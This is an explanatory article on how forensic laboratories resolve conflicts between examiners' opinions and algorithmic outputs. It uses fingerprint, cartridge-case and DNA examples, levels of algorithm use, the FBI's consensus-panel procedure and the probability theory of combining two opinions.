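# Resolving conflicts between forensic examiners' judgements and algorithmic outputs

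## What examiners and algorithms each report, and how they can conflict

Forensic comparison is used to determine whether two items share an origin, such as whether a fingermark on a window came from a suspect's finger or a cartridge case on the pavement came from a seized pistol. For most of the field's history, trained people made these comparisons by eye. Many laboratories now also run software that scores the same evidence, and its results sometimes disagree with theirs. In this section, the examiner is the practitioner who compares the items and forms an opinion, and the algorithm is any validated software or statistical model that scores, ranks or evaluates the evidence. A conflict arises when the examiner's judgement and the algorithm's output do not support the same reported result. Adjudication is the laboratory's written procedure for settling that conflict.

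### How an examiner reaches a conclusion

Fingerprint examiners in the United States follow a sequence called ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In analysis, the examiner studies the mark from the scene before seeing any suspect's print and categorises its "utility", the term used in NIST's *Standard for Examining Friction Ridge Impressions* (2020). In practice, this means deciding whether the mark is good enough to compare. ("Friction ridge" covers the ridged skin of palms and soles as well as fingertips.) In comparison, the examiner looks for similarities and differences between the mark and the known print. In evaluation, the examiner weighs these, and in verification a second examiner checks the result. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes the core judgement as a search for features that agree in placement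 and appearance, weighed against differences that cannot be explained by how the mark was recorded. There are few standard criteria for that judgement, and examiners differ from one another and from their own earlier decisions.

Firearms examiners work similarly. According to *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, they first check that an item has enough marks to compare, then check whether its class characteristics (those common to a whole make or model of gun) are consistent, and only then examine the individual characteristics that might identify one weapon.

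Examiners usually report a categorical conclusion, such as identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A ballot draft of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2023) gives fingerprint examiners a finer scale of five options, including two intermediate grades for marks that lean towards one source or towards two without justifying a firm decision. Under the draft, the examiner considers how probable the observed similarities and dissimilarities would be if the two items came from one origin (the same-source proposition) and if they came from different origins (the different-source proposition). The examiner must express the conclusion as an opinion, not a fact. Examiners may also draw on a statistical model alongside their training and experience, but the draft does not specify how to combine the two. The published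 edition of the standard (2025) expressly excludes from its scope how examiners arrive at the weight of their findings.

Some laboratories report a degree of support instead of a decision. An examiner might write that the findings are "far more probable" if one pistol fired both cartridge cases than if two pistols did.

### What the software returns

The oldest and most widespread tool is the automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database of known prints and returns a ranked list of candidates. Facial recognition search does the same with photographs. A ranked list is not an opinion about source, so the examiner still has to decide which candidate, if any, is the source. Some print always ranks first, even when the person who left the mark is not in the database, and large databases tend to return what *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in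 Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* calls close non-matches, prints from other people that look very much like the mark.

A similarity score measures how alike two items are on the features the software extracts. It is hard to interpret on its own, because a high score means little if items from different sources often reach it too. A quality score estimates how clear or usable a single item is before any comparison.

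The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the findings if one proposition is true, divided by their probability if the other is true. Suppose a fingermark agrees with a suspect's print to a degree that would occur 80 times in 100 if the suspect left the mark, and 2 times in 1,000 if someone else did. The LR is 0.8 divided by 0.002, or 400, so the agreement is 400 times as probable if the suspect left the mark as if someone else did. An LR below 1 would support the proposition that someone else left the mark, and an LR of 1 would support neither proposition. An LR of 400 does not mean the odds are 400 to 1 that the suspect left the mark, because those odds also depend on the rest of the evidence.

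*Comparison and interpretation of impressed marks left by a firearm* (Riva, Mattijssen and colleagues, 2020) describes how software converts similarity scores into an LR. When a pistol fires, its firing pin and its breech face (the metal surface behind the cartridge) press marks into the soft primer of the cartridge case. The system scans these marks in three dimensions and computes three similarity scores for each type of mark. A statistical step compresses the scores into two numbers. The system then estimates how common such numbers are in two reference sets, one of cartridge cases from the same firearm and the other of cartridge cases from different firearms. The LR is the ratio of the two densities, so it depends on which cartridge cases are in the reference sets.

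### Software that supplements and software that stands alone

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe the algorithm as a supplementary basis for the result when a person can make the comparison unaided, as with fingerprints or cartridge cases. The algorithm then adds a measurement to the person's opinion. With complex DNA mixtures, they describe it as the sole basis, because it supplies information that people would otherwise struggle to extract.

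Probabilistic genotyping software computes likelihood ratios for DNA profiles, including mixtures from several people. *When algorithms testify* explains that the software works out which combinations of contributors could plausibly have produced the observed pattern and compares the competing explanations. For a mixture of three people, one proposition might be that the suspect and two unknown people contributed, and the other that three unknown people did. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, cite figures from the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, who announced in March 2025 that 91 laboratories in the United States used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. An analyst still has to prepare the samples and enter settings, most importantly an estimate of how many people contributed, which can change the likelihood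 ratio a good deal.

A fingerprint examiner can reach a complete opinion of her own that conflicts with the algorithm's output. But a DNA analyst facing a four-person mixture often has no figure of her own to set against the software's, so any disagreement will be about whether the software should have been run on that sample, or with those settings. *From understanding to justifying* points out that statisticians understand what each parameter of a DNA model represents, whereas some other fields, notably biometrics, use deep-learning systems that perform well but do not offer that kind of explanation. An analyst who doubts a DNA result can therefore at least look for the assumption responsible.

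### Four kinds of conflict

Riva and colleagues ran a small test that contains examples of every kind. A specialist prepared seven sets, each with one questioned cartridge case and seven test fires. Eight qualified examiners from one European laboratory compared them in the usual way, while an operator put the same items through the system. Neither the examiners nor the operator knew the answers. The table gives the results for both types of mark combined. The system's figures are base-10 logarithms of the LR, so 2.8 means an LR of about 630. The examiners' figures run from −2 (findings far more probable if the firearms differ) to +2 (far more probable if they are the same).

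| Test | True origin | System's LR, as a power of ten (mean) | Examiners' conclusion (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same firearm | 2.8 | 2 |
| B | Different firearms | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| C | Same firearm | 10.6 | 2 |
| D | Same firearm | 23.1 | 2 |
| E | Different firearms | −2.0 | −2 |
| F | Same firearm | No result | 1.5 |
| G | Different firearms | −2.4 | −1.1 |

Seven sets cannot establish how often conflicts occur, but they do show how conflicts come about.

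In test B the system and the examiners disagreed about which proposition the marks supported. The combined LR averaged about 2,500 in favour of a single firearm, when in truth there were two. Most of the examiners found no support for either proposition, and the rest leaned towards different firearms. Riva and colleagues count all of these answers as agreeing with the truth, which is generous to the neutral examiners. The system erred because the two firing pins had similar overall shapes, and the score most sensitive to overall shape dominated the combined result. A score more sensitive to fine detail would have distinguished the pins better, but it lost its influence when the scores were combined. The breech-face marks alone gave LRs slightly in favour of different firearms, which was a warning sign.

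An examiner and an algorithm may favour the same proposition but differ widely on how strongly the evidence supports it. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports a pair of face images for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the proposition that both showed the same person. The likelihood ratio (LR) calculated for that pair was about 27. On the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' scale, "strong support" normally corresponds to LRs between 10,000 and 1,000,000, so the examiners' phrase implied evidence at least several hundred times stronger than the calculated LR.

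Some differences in reported strength arise only because examiners and algorithms use different scales. In tests A and D every examiner gave the top grade, while the system's LRs differed by a factor of about 10 to the power of 20. The examiners' scale has no higher grade for findings that go beyond the top threshold. The largest LRs should not be taken literally either, because Riva and colleagues warn that their method can underestimate how often rare scores occur and so overstate the LR. Whether examiner and algorithm agree is a separate question from calibration, which is whether the stated strengths match how often the propositions prove true.

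The firing-pin marks in test F produced a wider gap between the examiners and the system. The system correctly favoured the same firearm, with LRs of 100 million or more, while seven of the eight examiners judged the marks about equally probable whether they came from the same firearm or different ones. Most of the examiners explained afterwards that they could see no fine detail under the comparison microscope, but the three-dimensional scan had captured it. For this mark, a supplementary tool was supplying information that the examiners did not have, so whether software is supplementary or sole-basis can change within a single case.

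Examiners and algorithms can also disagree about whether an item is good enough to use. In the same test, the breech-face marks were too poor for the software to align, so it returned no result, but all eight examiners found support for the same firearm. The opposite can happen with fingerprints. Swofford and Champod note that an algorithm can assign some weight to marks that an examiner would set aside as having "no value". Such conflicts are easy to miss because, if the examiner rejects the mark at the outset and nobody runs the software, there are never two results to compare. The published fingerprint standard does not cover suitability decisions, so it gives laboratories no rule for either situation.

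An examiner may accept an algorithm's calculation but still object to the result, because the input was flawed or the algorithm doesn't suit the case. Primers sometimes carry scratches from their manufacture, and the cartridge-case system cannot distinguish these from marks made by the gun, so an examiner has to notice them beforehand. The brand of ammunition also matters. When Riva and colleagues replaced brand-specific reference data with a pool of four brands, the LRs for one brand correlated closely with the originals (R² = 0.97), but those for Winchester did so less closely (R² = 0.73). They advise against using the pool when data for the right brand are missing. In Test G, the two firing-pin marks differed so much in shape and size that the different-firearm set contained nothing comparable. The difference was plain to every examiner, but the study's review rules required the LR for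 that mark to be discarded.

Such conflicts also arise in DNA analysis. Jin and colleagues report that courts in two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range covered by the laboratory's own validation. The choice of model can matter as much as the sample. *Stutter Modeling in Probabilistic Genotyping for Forensic DNA Analysis* compared two versions of one program that differ in how they handle stutter, the small false peaks produced when DNA is copied. In the most extreme case, a mixture with an estimated three contributors, the two LRs differed by a factor of about 334,000, and the versions supported opposite propositions at two of the genetic markers. An analyst who rejected the older version's result would be disputing how the model explained the peaks, and could still accept every peak as real.

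### Leaning too far either way

Automation bias means giving an algorithm's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. An examiner shows this bias by favouring a print because AFIS ranked it first, when the ridges do not justify the choice.

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Swofford and Champod expect it to be strong in forensic work, where experts make the decisions, the stakes are high and the software makes visible mistakes.

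Both definitions depend on accuracy, which a single case seldom reveals. An override, a decision to report something other than what the algorithm's output supports, is therefore not in itself a sign of aversion. An examiner who overrode the combined LR in test B would have been right, but from the outside that decision would have looked the same as dismissing the firing-pin result in test F, which would have thrown away good evidence.

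In casework, nobody knows the correct answer. Swofford and Champod therefore want laboratories to decide beforehand whether the examiner sees the algorithm's output before or after forming an opinion, how far the reported result depends on that output, and how to resolve a conflict. They sort the possible arrangements into six levels of algorithm use. Riva and colleagues add that the casefile should include every computed LR, even those the examiner dismisses, along with the reasons for dismissing them. When the examiner and the algorithm disagree, a laboratory needs to know which result to report, who has the authority to decide, and what it must record about the result it sets aside.

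## Written procedures for settling a conflict

Swofford and Champod want a laboratory to have seven things in place before it uses an algorithm in casework. Its staff need a general education in probability and statistics, training on the particular program, and a competency test before they use it on real evidence. The program needs validation, meaning tests on samples of known origin that resemble casework in type and quality, and then verification, meaning evidence that it performs as well when the laboratory itself uses it. Afterwards the laboratory has to monitor both the program and its users through proficiency tests and audits. The laboratory also needs written protocols, which must include a procedure for adjudicating conflicts between examiner and algorithm.

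The protocols should be public, and they should also state what an examiner may enter into the program, when to run it, and how to account for its output in the report. Clear rules on these points prevent some conflicts. For example, if the protocol for cartridge cases lists the ammunition brands that the reference data cover, nobody has to argue about whether a brand is suitable after seeing the LR. These rules do not help when the item is suitable and the operator has run the program correctly, but the examiner still disagrees with the output.

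### Six levels of algorithm use

Swofford and Champod base their scheme on three questions they want a laboratory to answer beforehand: whether the examiner's opinion comes before or after the output, how much the result depends on the output, and how conflicts are handled. The order matters because an examiner who has seen the output can no longer give an opinion that is independent of it. The degree of dependence determines what the laboratory has left if the output is wrong or a court excludes it. The answers to these two questions limit the possible answers to the third. For example, if no examiner forms an opinion, the only dispute left is whether the program suited the evidence and ran properly.

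Swofford and Champod combine the answers into six levels, modelled on the car industry's scale of driving automation.

| Level | Examiner's part | Algorithm's part | Who or what settles a conflict | Basis for the reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Forms the opinion | None | Not applicable | Examiner's opinion |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | Forms the opinion first | Optional check afterwards | The examiner, at her discretion | Examiner's opinion |
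| 2. Algorithm quality control | Forms the opinion first | Compulsory check afterwards | Standard operating procedures | Examiner's opinion, supported by the algorithm |
| 3. Algorithm-informed evaluation | Forms the opinion after seeing the output | Runs first and informs the opinion | Standard operating procedures | Algorithm's output, supported by the examiner |
| 4. Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Checks that the program suits the evidence and runs correctly | Produces the conclusion | Standard operating procedures | Algorithm's output |
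| 5. Algorithm only | None | Produces the conclusion | Not applicable | Algorithm's output |

Swofford and Champod place AFIS searches at Level 0, even though AFIS uses algorithms, because it finds candidates and plays no formal part in evaluating them. But an examiner who works from an AFIS list sees the software's ranking before forming an opinion, and that order of events defines Level 3. A laboratory could therefore class itself at Level 0 and have no procedure for conflicts, while its examiners accept or reject the software's top-ranked candidate every day.

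Swofford and Champod's description of Level 3 is ambiguous. Their table gives the algorithm's output as the basis for the conclusion, with the examiner in support. Their text, however, describes the output as one of many factors behind the examiner's opinion, so the evidence would probably still be usable if a court excluded the algorithm. A laboratory that adopts Level 3 has to choose between these descriptions because they imply different results when the examiner and the algorithm conflict.

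### One fingerprint case at four levels

Suppose an examiner compares a fingermark from a window with a suspect's print and concludes that the suspect left it. Her laboratory allows an identification only if the algorithm's LR is at least 10,000, but the LR for this pair is 400 (both figures are invented). Her conclusion and the LR both support the suspect as the source, so the conflict is about whether the evidence is strong enough for an identification.

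At Level 1, the laboratory reports an identification. The examiner decides whether to run the algorithm and, if she does, how to interpret its output of 400. The output might prompt her to ask for a second opinion through the usual procedure, but she doesn't have to. The report leaves the algorithm out because its output is not a formal part of the examination. Swofford and Champod concede that nothing at this level prevents an examiner from improperly discounting an output that contradicts her. The laboratory would also struggle to find out how often this happened unless it separately required examiners to record every run.

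At Level 2, the examiner must run the algorithm after forming her opinion. Since 400 is below the threshold, the laboratory cannot report an identification on her opinion alone, and the case goes to adjudication. Swofford and Champod do not specify the outcome. The laboratory might report an inconclusive result or, if its scale allows, a weaker degree of support. It might still report an identification if the review found that someone had used a poor image. Swofford and Champod concede that this order prevents the examiner from using the output when she weighs the evidence.

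Swofford and Champod class the algorithm at Level 2 as a quality control that is not part of the basis for interpretation. But in this case the examiner holds the same opinion at Levels 1 and 2, and the laboratory may still report different results. Judged by their own question about dependence, the result at Level 2 therefore relies quite heavily on the algorithm whenever the algorithm and the examiner conflict.

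At Level 3, the examiner sees the output of 400 before she makes up her mind, so the conflict may never appear. She might settle on a weaker conclusion than she would have reached alone. That could be a sensible use of good information or automation bias, and the casefile would not show which. If she still favours identification, the laboratory cannot report it without adjudication, because the output must also meet the criterion. Swofford and Champod concede that the result at this level still depends on subjective elements. A laboratory moving from Level 2 to Level 3 would probably record fewer conflicts, whether or not its results had improved. It could guard against this by having examiners write down a provisional opinion before they see the output.

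At Level 4, no examiner forms an opinion on whether the suspect left the mark. The laboratory reports the LR of 400, or whatever conclusion its procedures attach to that value. The examiner who oversees the process can object that the mark was unsuitable or that someone ran the program incorrectly, but not that the ridges look more alike than the LR implies. Swofford and Champod concede that courts may be less receptive to a "black box" algorithm, whose route to a result is hard to explain. They also acknowledge that the fingerprint algorithms available in 2021 did not capture every feature examiners can use. If such features persuaded the examiner in this case, the LR of 400 may understate the strength of the evidence, but she cannot raise that objection under a Level 4 procedure.

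At Level 5, there is nobody to object to the algorithm's output. Swofford and Champod consider this level impractical for partial and degraded marks, though it may suit comparisons between clean prints taken from known people.

Swofford and Champod advise laboratories to start with a short pilot at Level 1 and move up one level at a time. For fingerprints they suggest Level 2 or 3 as the target, because examiners would keep a say in the result, training would cost less than at higher levels, and courts would not have to rely on the examiner's word alone. These are mostly reasons why people would accept the arrangement. On scientific grounds alone, Swofford and Champod think practitioners should move swiftly to the higher levels, where results would be more objective and consistent. Their recommendation is a compromise and does not rest on a finding that Level 2 or 3 gives the most accurate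 results.

### A threshold and an "impossibility"

In this example, the laboratory chooses its own threshold. According to Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), the international standard ISO 21043-4:2025 sets a different kind of condition, allowing a categorical conclusion if, in the practitioner's judgement, "it would be impossible to obtain the observation if any alternative proposition were true". They argue that this appeal to impossibility creates a profound theoretical problem that has seldom been examined at length.

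The condition also affects conflicts with algorithms. The numerator of a likelihood ratio (LR) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so an LR of 400 means the findings have a probability of at most 1 in 400 if the prints come from different people. For an LR of 10,000, the maximum is 1 in 10,000. For any finite LR above zero, the algorithm has assigned a nonzero probability to finding such agreement between prints from different people.

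An examiner who makes an identification on the ISO condition therefore disagrees with the algorithm even when the likelihood ratio (LR) exceeds the laboratory's threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. To defend her conclusion, she would have to argue that the calculation is wrong or that features it omits rule out every other source. A laboratory that reports degrees of support avoids this problem because it can treat the dispute as a question of how large the LR should be.

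### What "standard operating procedures" leaves open

Swofford and Champod would settle conflicts at Levels 2, 3 and 4 through "standard operating procedures". The examiner would then not decide alone, but a laboratory would still have to write the procedures. For Levels 2 and 3, Swofford and Champod recommend a protocol by Montani and colleagues, "Resolving differing expert opinions" (2019), as a reasonable framework, but do not set out its steps. As its title indicates, the protocol deals with differences between experts, so a laboratory that used it would have to decide how to treat a program as one of the parties.

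Some procedures deliberately leave room for judgement. *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), a United States laboratory's procedure for using STRmix, describes interpretation as a matter of professional judgement and expertise, and says that "not every situation can or should be covered by a pre-set rule". Its guidelines set minimum criteria, based on validation studies and published literature, to keep interpretation objective and consistent between analysts.

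Relying on "professional judgement" is reasonable for a DNA mixture nobody foresaw, but it does not settle whose judgement counts when an analyst objects to the software's output. The choice is also starker than with fingerprints. Swofford and Champod point out that when the algorithm is the sole basis for the result, courts can do little except rely on the output or discount it altogether. The adjudicator in such a case mostly decides whether to report the likelihood ratio, rerun the analysis with different settings, or report no result.

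### How the FBI handled disputes between examiners

The FBI's handling of disagreements between two people shows in more detail what a procedure can contain. *Disagreements in Technical Work*, by Gische and Thompson, describes how the Bureau's latent print units, which examine marks from crime scenes, replaced one procedure with another. The slides are undated but refer to a symposium held in 2015, so they describe the policy in that year or later, and it may have changed since.

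The units counted a disagreement when a verifier or reviewer reached a different technical decision from the original examiner. The decision could concern the analysis, comparison or evaluation of a print, or the rejection of a digital image. Consultations, in which one examiner asks another to look at a print, did not count, so the statistics leave out cases in which an examiner changed her mind after consulting a colleague.

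Under the old policy, a dispute that the two examiners could not settle went to the unit chief, technical leader or a third party, then to the section chief, a Scientific Review Board and finally the Laboratory Director. It ended when the examiners agreed or the Director decided. Those involved were not allowed to discuss it with anyone outside the process. Two disputes reached the Director, both from the latent print units.

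Gische and Thompson considered this process adversarial because it set two examiners' opinions against each other when neither research nor the facts of the case could show which was right. Studies had already found that fingerprint examiners sometimes disagree. Many disputes concerned borderline prints or less definitive decisions, such as whether a mark had value or a comparison was inconclusive. The examiners may also have been influenced by commitment bias, the tendency to stick to a position already taken. They had no technical help or guided discussion at the early stages and few options at the later ones.

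The units then considered five alternatives, each with a drawback.

| Option | Drawback noted by Gische and Thompson |
|---|---|
| The two examiners settle it one-on-one | Does not work in every situation |
| A senior person, such as a supervisor, decides | Reduces the result to one person's conclusion |
| Revert to the most conservative conclusion | Hides errors, and results become more conservative over time |
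| Report more than one conclusion | Confuses the agency that submitted the evidence and makes lawyers nervous |
| Seek a consensus decision | Takes a lot of resources, and groups have biases of their own |

They chose consensus, after discussions with London's Metropolitan Police about its own process and a look at research in which feedback from an expert consensus improved performance. The new procedure worked as follows:

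1. The two examiners met and tried to agree. They kept all their records and kept the dispute to themselves.
2. If they failed, they notified their supervisor, who prepared a packet containing images of the prints and a form for recording the process.
3. The technical leader, who oversaw the process but never officially compared the prints, chose three qualified examiners from inside the organisation.
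4. Each of the three analysed and compared the prints blind and marked the features on an image. Their instructions told them to avoid forming an evaluation opinion at this stage.
5. The three met, recorded their observations and agreed on one or more recommendations. They did not have to be unanimous.
6. The technical leader joined them, and they explained the support for every opinion. The leader then revealed information in stages, a practice known as sequential unmasking, and the panel signed a final recommendation.
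7. The technical leader decided what to report, after considering the recommendation, information about the case and the risks of each possible conclusion. The form recorded the decision and the reasons for it.
8. Someone who agreed with the result issued the report. The technical leader could do so, and also considered whether anyone needed retraining.

The procedure separates tasks that the old policy had combined. People who had not taken a side looked at the prints first, and someone who had not compared the prints made the decision. Nobody had to sign a result they disagreed with.

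The leader's use of case information is harder to defend. If the leader knows that a suspect has confessed, for example, the confession may influence which recommendation seems safer, although it does not affect how well the ridges agree. Recording the reasons helps a later reader notice this only if the leader is aware of the influence.

The units did describe the process in their reports. According to the sample wording, a panel independently reviewed the prints and "formulated a consensus of opinion" to resolve a disagreement between two examiners. This could mislead readers, because if the panel split, the technical leader could make the final choice. The wording also omits what the two original examiners concluded, so a defence lawyer would learn of the dispute but not whether one examiner had excluded her client.

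The units used the panel three times in one year. Gische and Thompson add that changes to their definitions may have reduced the number. The participants responded well, the agencies that had submitted the evidence had not commented, and none of the three cases had gone to trial. This is evidence that a laboratory can run such a panel, and that staff may prefer it to the old one. The three cases provide little evidence about accuracy, since nobody knew the true source of the prints. They also do not provide a rate of disagreement, because Gische and Thompson do not report how many comparisons the units made that year.

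### When management is part of the problem

A procedure that sends disputes upwards depends on the people at the top. In *Final Report*, Sofronoff (2022), the commissioner of an inquiry into the state forensic DNA laboratory in Queensland, Australia, found serious problems going back many years, some of which amounted to "grave maladministration involving dishonesty". Several of the laboratory's scientists had complained for years about a lack of scientific integrity, and Sofronoff says their voices were suppressed. When newspaper reports raised doubts, ministers relied on misleading information from the laboratory's managing scientist and assured the public that all was well. Sofronoff credits scientists who risked retribution, a police inspector, journalists, an outside forensic biologist and a murder victim's mother with eventually exposing the problems.

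The inquiry covered far more than disputes over particular results, and it was not about algorithms. It is relevant to adjudication because a written procedure for disagreements offers little protection if staff fear using it or if managers misreport what they hear. The FBI's old policy would have suited such a laboratory poorly, since it sent disputes through management and barred participants from discussing them outside the process. The consensus panel involves more examiners, but they all work for the same organisation, and one official still makes the final decision.

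According to Queensland Health's *The Commission of Inquiry into Forensic DNA Testing in Queensland*, the government accepted all 123 recommendations in the final report. An interim arrangement, intended to provide independent expert oversight, included a board of management and a DNA science advisory sub-committee. Outside review is especially useful for algorithms because the manager who chose a program, paid for it and defended it in court may be badly placed to judge a complaint that it gives the wrong answer for a certain kind of mark.

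### Putting a program in the second examiner's place

Some procedures written for two people do not work well for a conflict between an examiner and a program. One example is the meeting that begins the FBI's process. Two examiners can persuade each other, but argument does not change a program's output. If the meeting is meant to produce agreement, only the examiner can change her position, so the procedure puts pressure on her to withdraw her judgement.

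A laboratory could replace the meeting with a check on what went into the calculation. In the window case, a colleague would confirm that the examiner used the right image and settings, and that the mark's quality fell within the range covered by validation. The colleague would then list what the program measured and compare this with the features behind the examiner's opinion. Swofford and Champod's training requirement would make this possible, since they want practitioners to know which features an algorithm uses and how much its output may change as the inputs vary. For a black-box program they accept a conceptual understanding, so the colleague could say less about why this pair produced an LR of 400.

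Blind re-examination also needs a different approach, because rerunning a program that always returns the same value for the same input adds no information. But some fingerprint programs use features that an examiner has marked by hand, and another examiner may mark the same print differently. The FBI's panel members already marked the prints blind, so a laboratory could run the algorithm on each of their three sets of markings. If the LRs were 300, 450 and 500, the low value would probably not be due to the first examiner's marking. If they were 300, 20,000 and 60,000, the dispute would be about what is visible in the mark, which the three examiners could discuss.

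Agreement between an examiner and the program also shows less when she marks the features by hand. The output is then not a fully independent check on her opinion, because a mistaken feature can raise both her confidence and the LR. Swofford and Champod want protocols to define what may go into the program. One useful rule would be for examiners to finish marking before they see any output, so that nobody can keep adding features until the LR clears the threshold.

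Unlike a human colleague, a program can be tested on a large number of similar cases when its result is disputed. The laboratory could take several hundred pairs of prints known to come from the same finger, reduce them to the quality of the window mark, and count how many LRs fall below 10,000. The result of 400 would be ordinary for a true match of that quality if 40 per cent did, but a more serious warning if only 1 per cent did. The laboratory would also need to run the same test on pairs of prints from different people to see how often their LRs reach 400. Good validation data should already contain much of this information, so an adjudicator should check it before convening a panel.

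The FBI's list of drawbacks applies to some of the simpler rules. Suppose the Level 2 procedure simply changed an identification to inconclusive whenever the LR was below 10,000. Such a rule defaults to the conservative conclusion, a practice that Gische and Thompson found hides errors. If the algorithm regularly gave LRs that were too low for a certain type of mark, the laboratory would keep reporting inconclusive results without discovering the fault. Examiners might also stop proposing identifications that they expected to fail. To notice either problem, the laboratory would have to log the original opinion and the LR for each conflict and review the log as part of its monitoring.

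A rule that the examiner's view prevails has the opposite fault, the same weakness as Level 1. Commitment bias makes it worse, because the examiner recorded her conclusion before she saw the output. Someone else should therefore decide. The FBI gives the decision to a person who has not compared the prints, and this would work as well for a disagreement with a program as for one with a second examiner.

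Whoever settles the conflict has some reason to lean towards caution. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* found that comparisons on which firearms examiners disagreed tended to have lower likelihood ratios, and suggested that examiners might need to be more cautious about them. This fits the FBI's observation that disputes often involve borderline prints. But both findings concern disagreements between people. An examiner and an algorithm can also disagree about a clear, strong mark because they rely on different features, as when a three-dimensional scan captures detail that a microscope misses. Automatically weakening the conclusion would then discard good evidence.

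Staff time is a further constraint. The FBI panel needed three examiners and a technical leader, and the units called on it three times in a year. At Level 2, every identification goes through the algorithm, so a strict threshold could produce far more conflicts than arise between two examiners. A laboratory could reserve the panel for conflicts that remain unresolved after the check on inputs and the comparison with validation data. It should also estimate the number of such cases beforehand by running the algorithm on old casework, or it may end up lowering the threshold to clear a backlog.

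The report also needs different wording. Under the FBI's formula, the report in the window case would mention a panel and a disagreement but not the algorithm. A more informative report would state that the first examiner concluded identification and that the algorithm returned an LR of 400 against a required 10,000. It would also name the person who decided the reported result and give the reasons. If the panel was divided, the report should include that too.

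## What probability theory says about a disagreement

An examiner's conclusion and an algorithm's output are both evidence about whether two items share a source, and probability theory has rules for combining them. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions*, apply a method that Peter Morris developed in the 1970s for people who must act on expert opinion. A juror, or an adjudicator in a laboratory, treats each opinion as new information, whether it comes from a person or a program. She estimates how probable the opinion was if the items share a source, and how probable it was if they do not. She divides the first probability by the second to get her own likelihood ratio (LR) for the opinion, which may differ from any LR the expert reports. She then multiplies her earlier odds that the items share a source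 by her LR. In Lund and Iyer's example, odds of 1 to 10 and an LR of 100 produce odds of 10 to 1.

### Multiplying two likelihood ratios

Consider a simplified example with invented figures, in which an examiner and an algorithm can each answer only "same source" or "different source". The examiner answers "same source" for 90 per cent of same-source pairs (her sensitivity) and for 2 per cent of different-source pairs (her false-positive rate). The algorithm has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A "same source" answer from the examiner alone has an LR of 0.90/0.02, or 45. The same answer from the algorithm alone has an LR of 0.95/0.05, or 19. A "different source" answer from the algorithm has an LR of 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

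The calculation is simplest if the errors are independent given the truth. This means that, among different-source pairs, the algorithm errs as often on the pairs the examiner gets right as on those she gets wrong, and that the same holds among same-source pairs. The probabilities then multiply, and so do the likelihood ratios:

LR for both answers = LR for the examiner's answer × LR for the algorithm's answer

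The table shows the expected results for 10,000 pairs of each type.

| Examiner | Algorithm | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs | Combined LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | Same source | 8,550 | 10 | 855 |
| Same source | Different source | 450 | 190 | 2.4 |
| Different source | Same source | 950 | 490 | 1.9 |
| Different source | Different source | 50 | 9,310 | 1/186 |

If the algorithm's output contradicts the examiner's "same source", the LR falls from 45 to about 2.4. Someone who started with even odds would end up about 70 per cent sure that the items share a source. That is too weak for an identification, and it does not support an exclusion because it still favours a common source. An adjudicator who reported only the examiner's LR of 45, or only the algorithm's LR of 1/19, would overstate the evidence.

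In the opposite conflict, the LR is about 1.9, so the evidence still slightly favours a single source. The examiner misses 10 per cent of same-source pairs, so her "different source" has an LR of only about 1/10, which does not outweigh the algorithm's LR of 19.

### Requiring both to agree

A laboratory might report an identification only when the examiner and the algorithm both favour it. In the example, they both favour it for only 10 of the 10,000 different-source pairs, so the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the examiner alone. But the laboratory also misses 14.5 per cent of same-source pairs instead of 10 per cent.

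Compared with relying on the examiner alone, the rule prevents 190 false identifications but loses 450 correct ones. If casework contained equal numbers of same-source and different-source pairs, the laboratory would lose about 2.4 correct identifications for every false one it avoided. Many people would accept that trade-off in a criminal case, but accepting it requires a judgement about the harm of each error, which cannot be derived from probability theory.

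Under this rule, a report that says only "no identification" also leaves out information the reader needs. The phrase would cover both conflicts that lean slightly towards a single source and cases in which both answers were "different source", where the LR is 1/186.

### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because some different-source pairs look very much alike and may mislead both the examiner and the algorithm. Suppose that 10 per cent of different-source pairs are this hard, and that they produce all the false positives. Suppose also that the examiner errs on 20 per cent of these hard pairs and the algorithm on 50 per cent, so their overall false-positive rates are still 2 and 5 per cent. Even if their errors are independent within the hard group, both err on 1 per cent of all different-source pairs (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50), which is ten times the 0.1 per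 cent expected if their errors were independent across all such pairs.

In the worst case, the agreement rule prevents none of the examiner's false positives. If 5 per cent of different-source pairs are hard, and the algorithm accepts all of these while the examiner accepts 40 per cent of them, then the algorithm also accepts every pair that the examiner wrongly accepts. The false positive rate stays at 2 per cent, and the laboratory still loses some correct identifications.

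The general formula allows for this:

LR for both answers = LR for the examiner's answer × LR for the algorithm's answer, given what the examiner answered

The last term measures how much the algorithm adds once the examiner's answer is known. If both wrongly report "same source" on the same 1 per cent of different-source pairs, and misses remain independent, an agreement on "same source" has an LR of about 86 instead of 855. The LR for the conflict in which only the examiner favours one source rises from 2.4 to 4.5, because fewer of her false positives now end in a conflict. If misses also cluster on the same pairs, that figure can fall again. Shared errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence, but their effect on a conflict depends on how much the false positives and the misses each overlap.

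Separate error rates for the examiner and the algorithm don't show how often both are wrong about the same item. To measure that, a laboratory has to test both on the same items and count the shared errors. The two may make fewer shared errors when they use different features. In test D of the cartridge-case study by Riva and colleagues, the examiners relied on fine striations on the slope of the firing-pin mark, an area that the system had cut out before its comparison. Riva and colleagues conclude that any process for reconciling the examiner and the algorithm must account for such differences.

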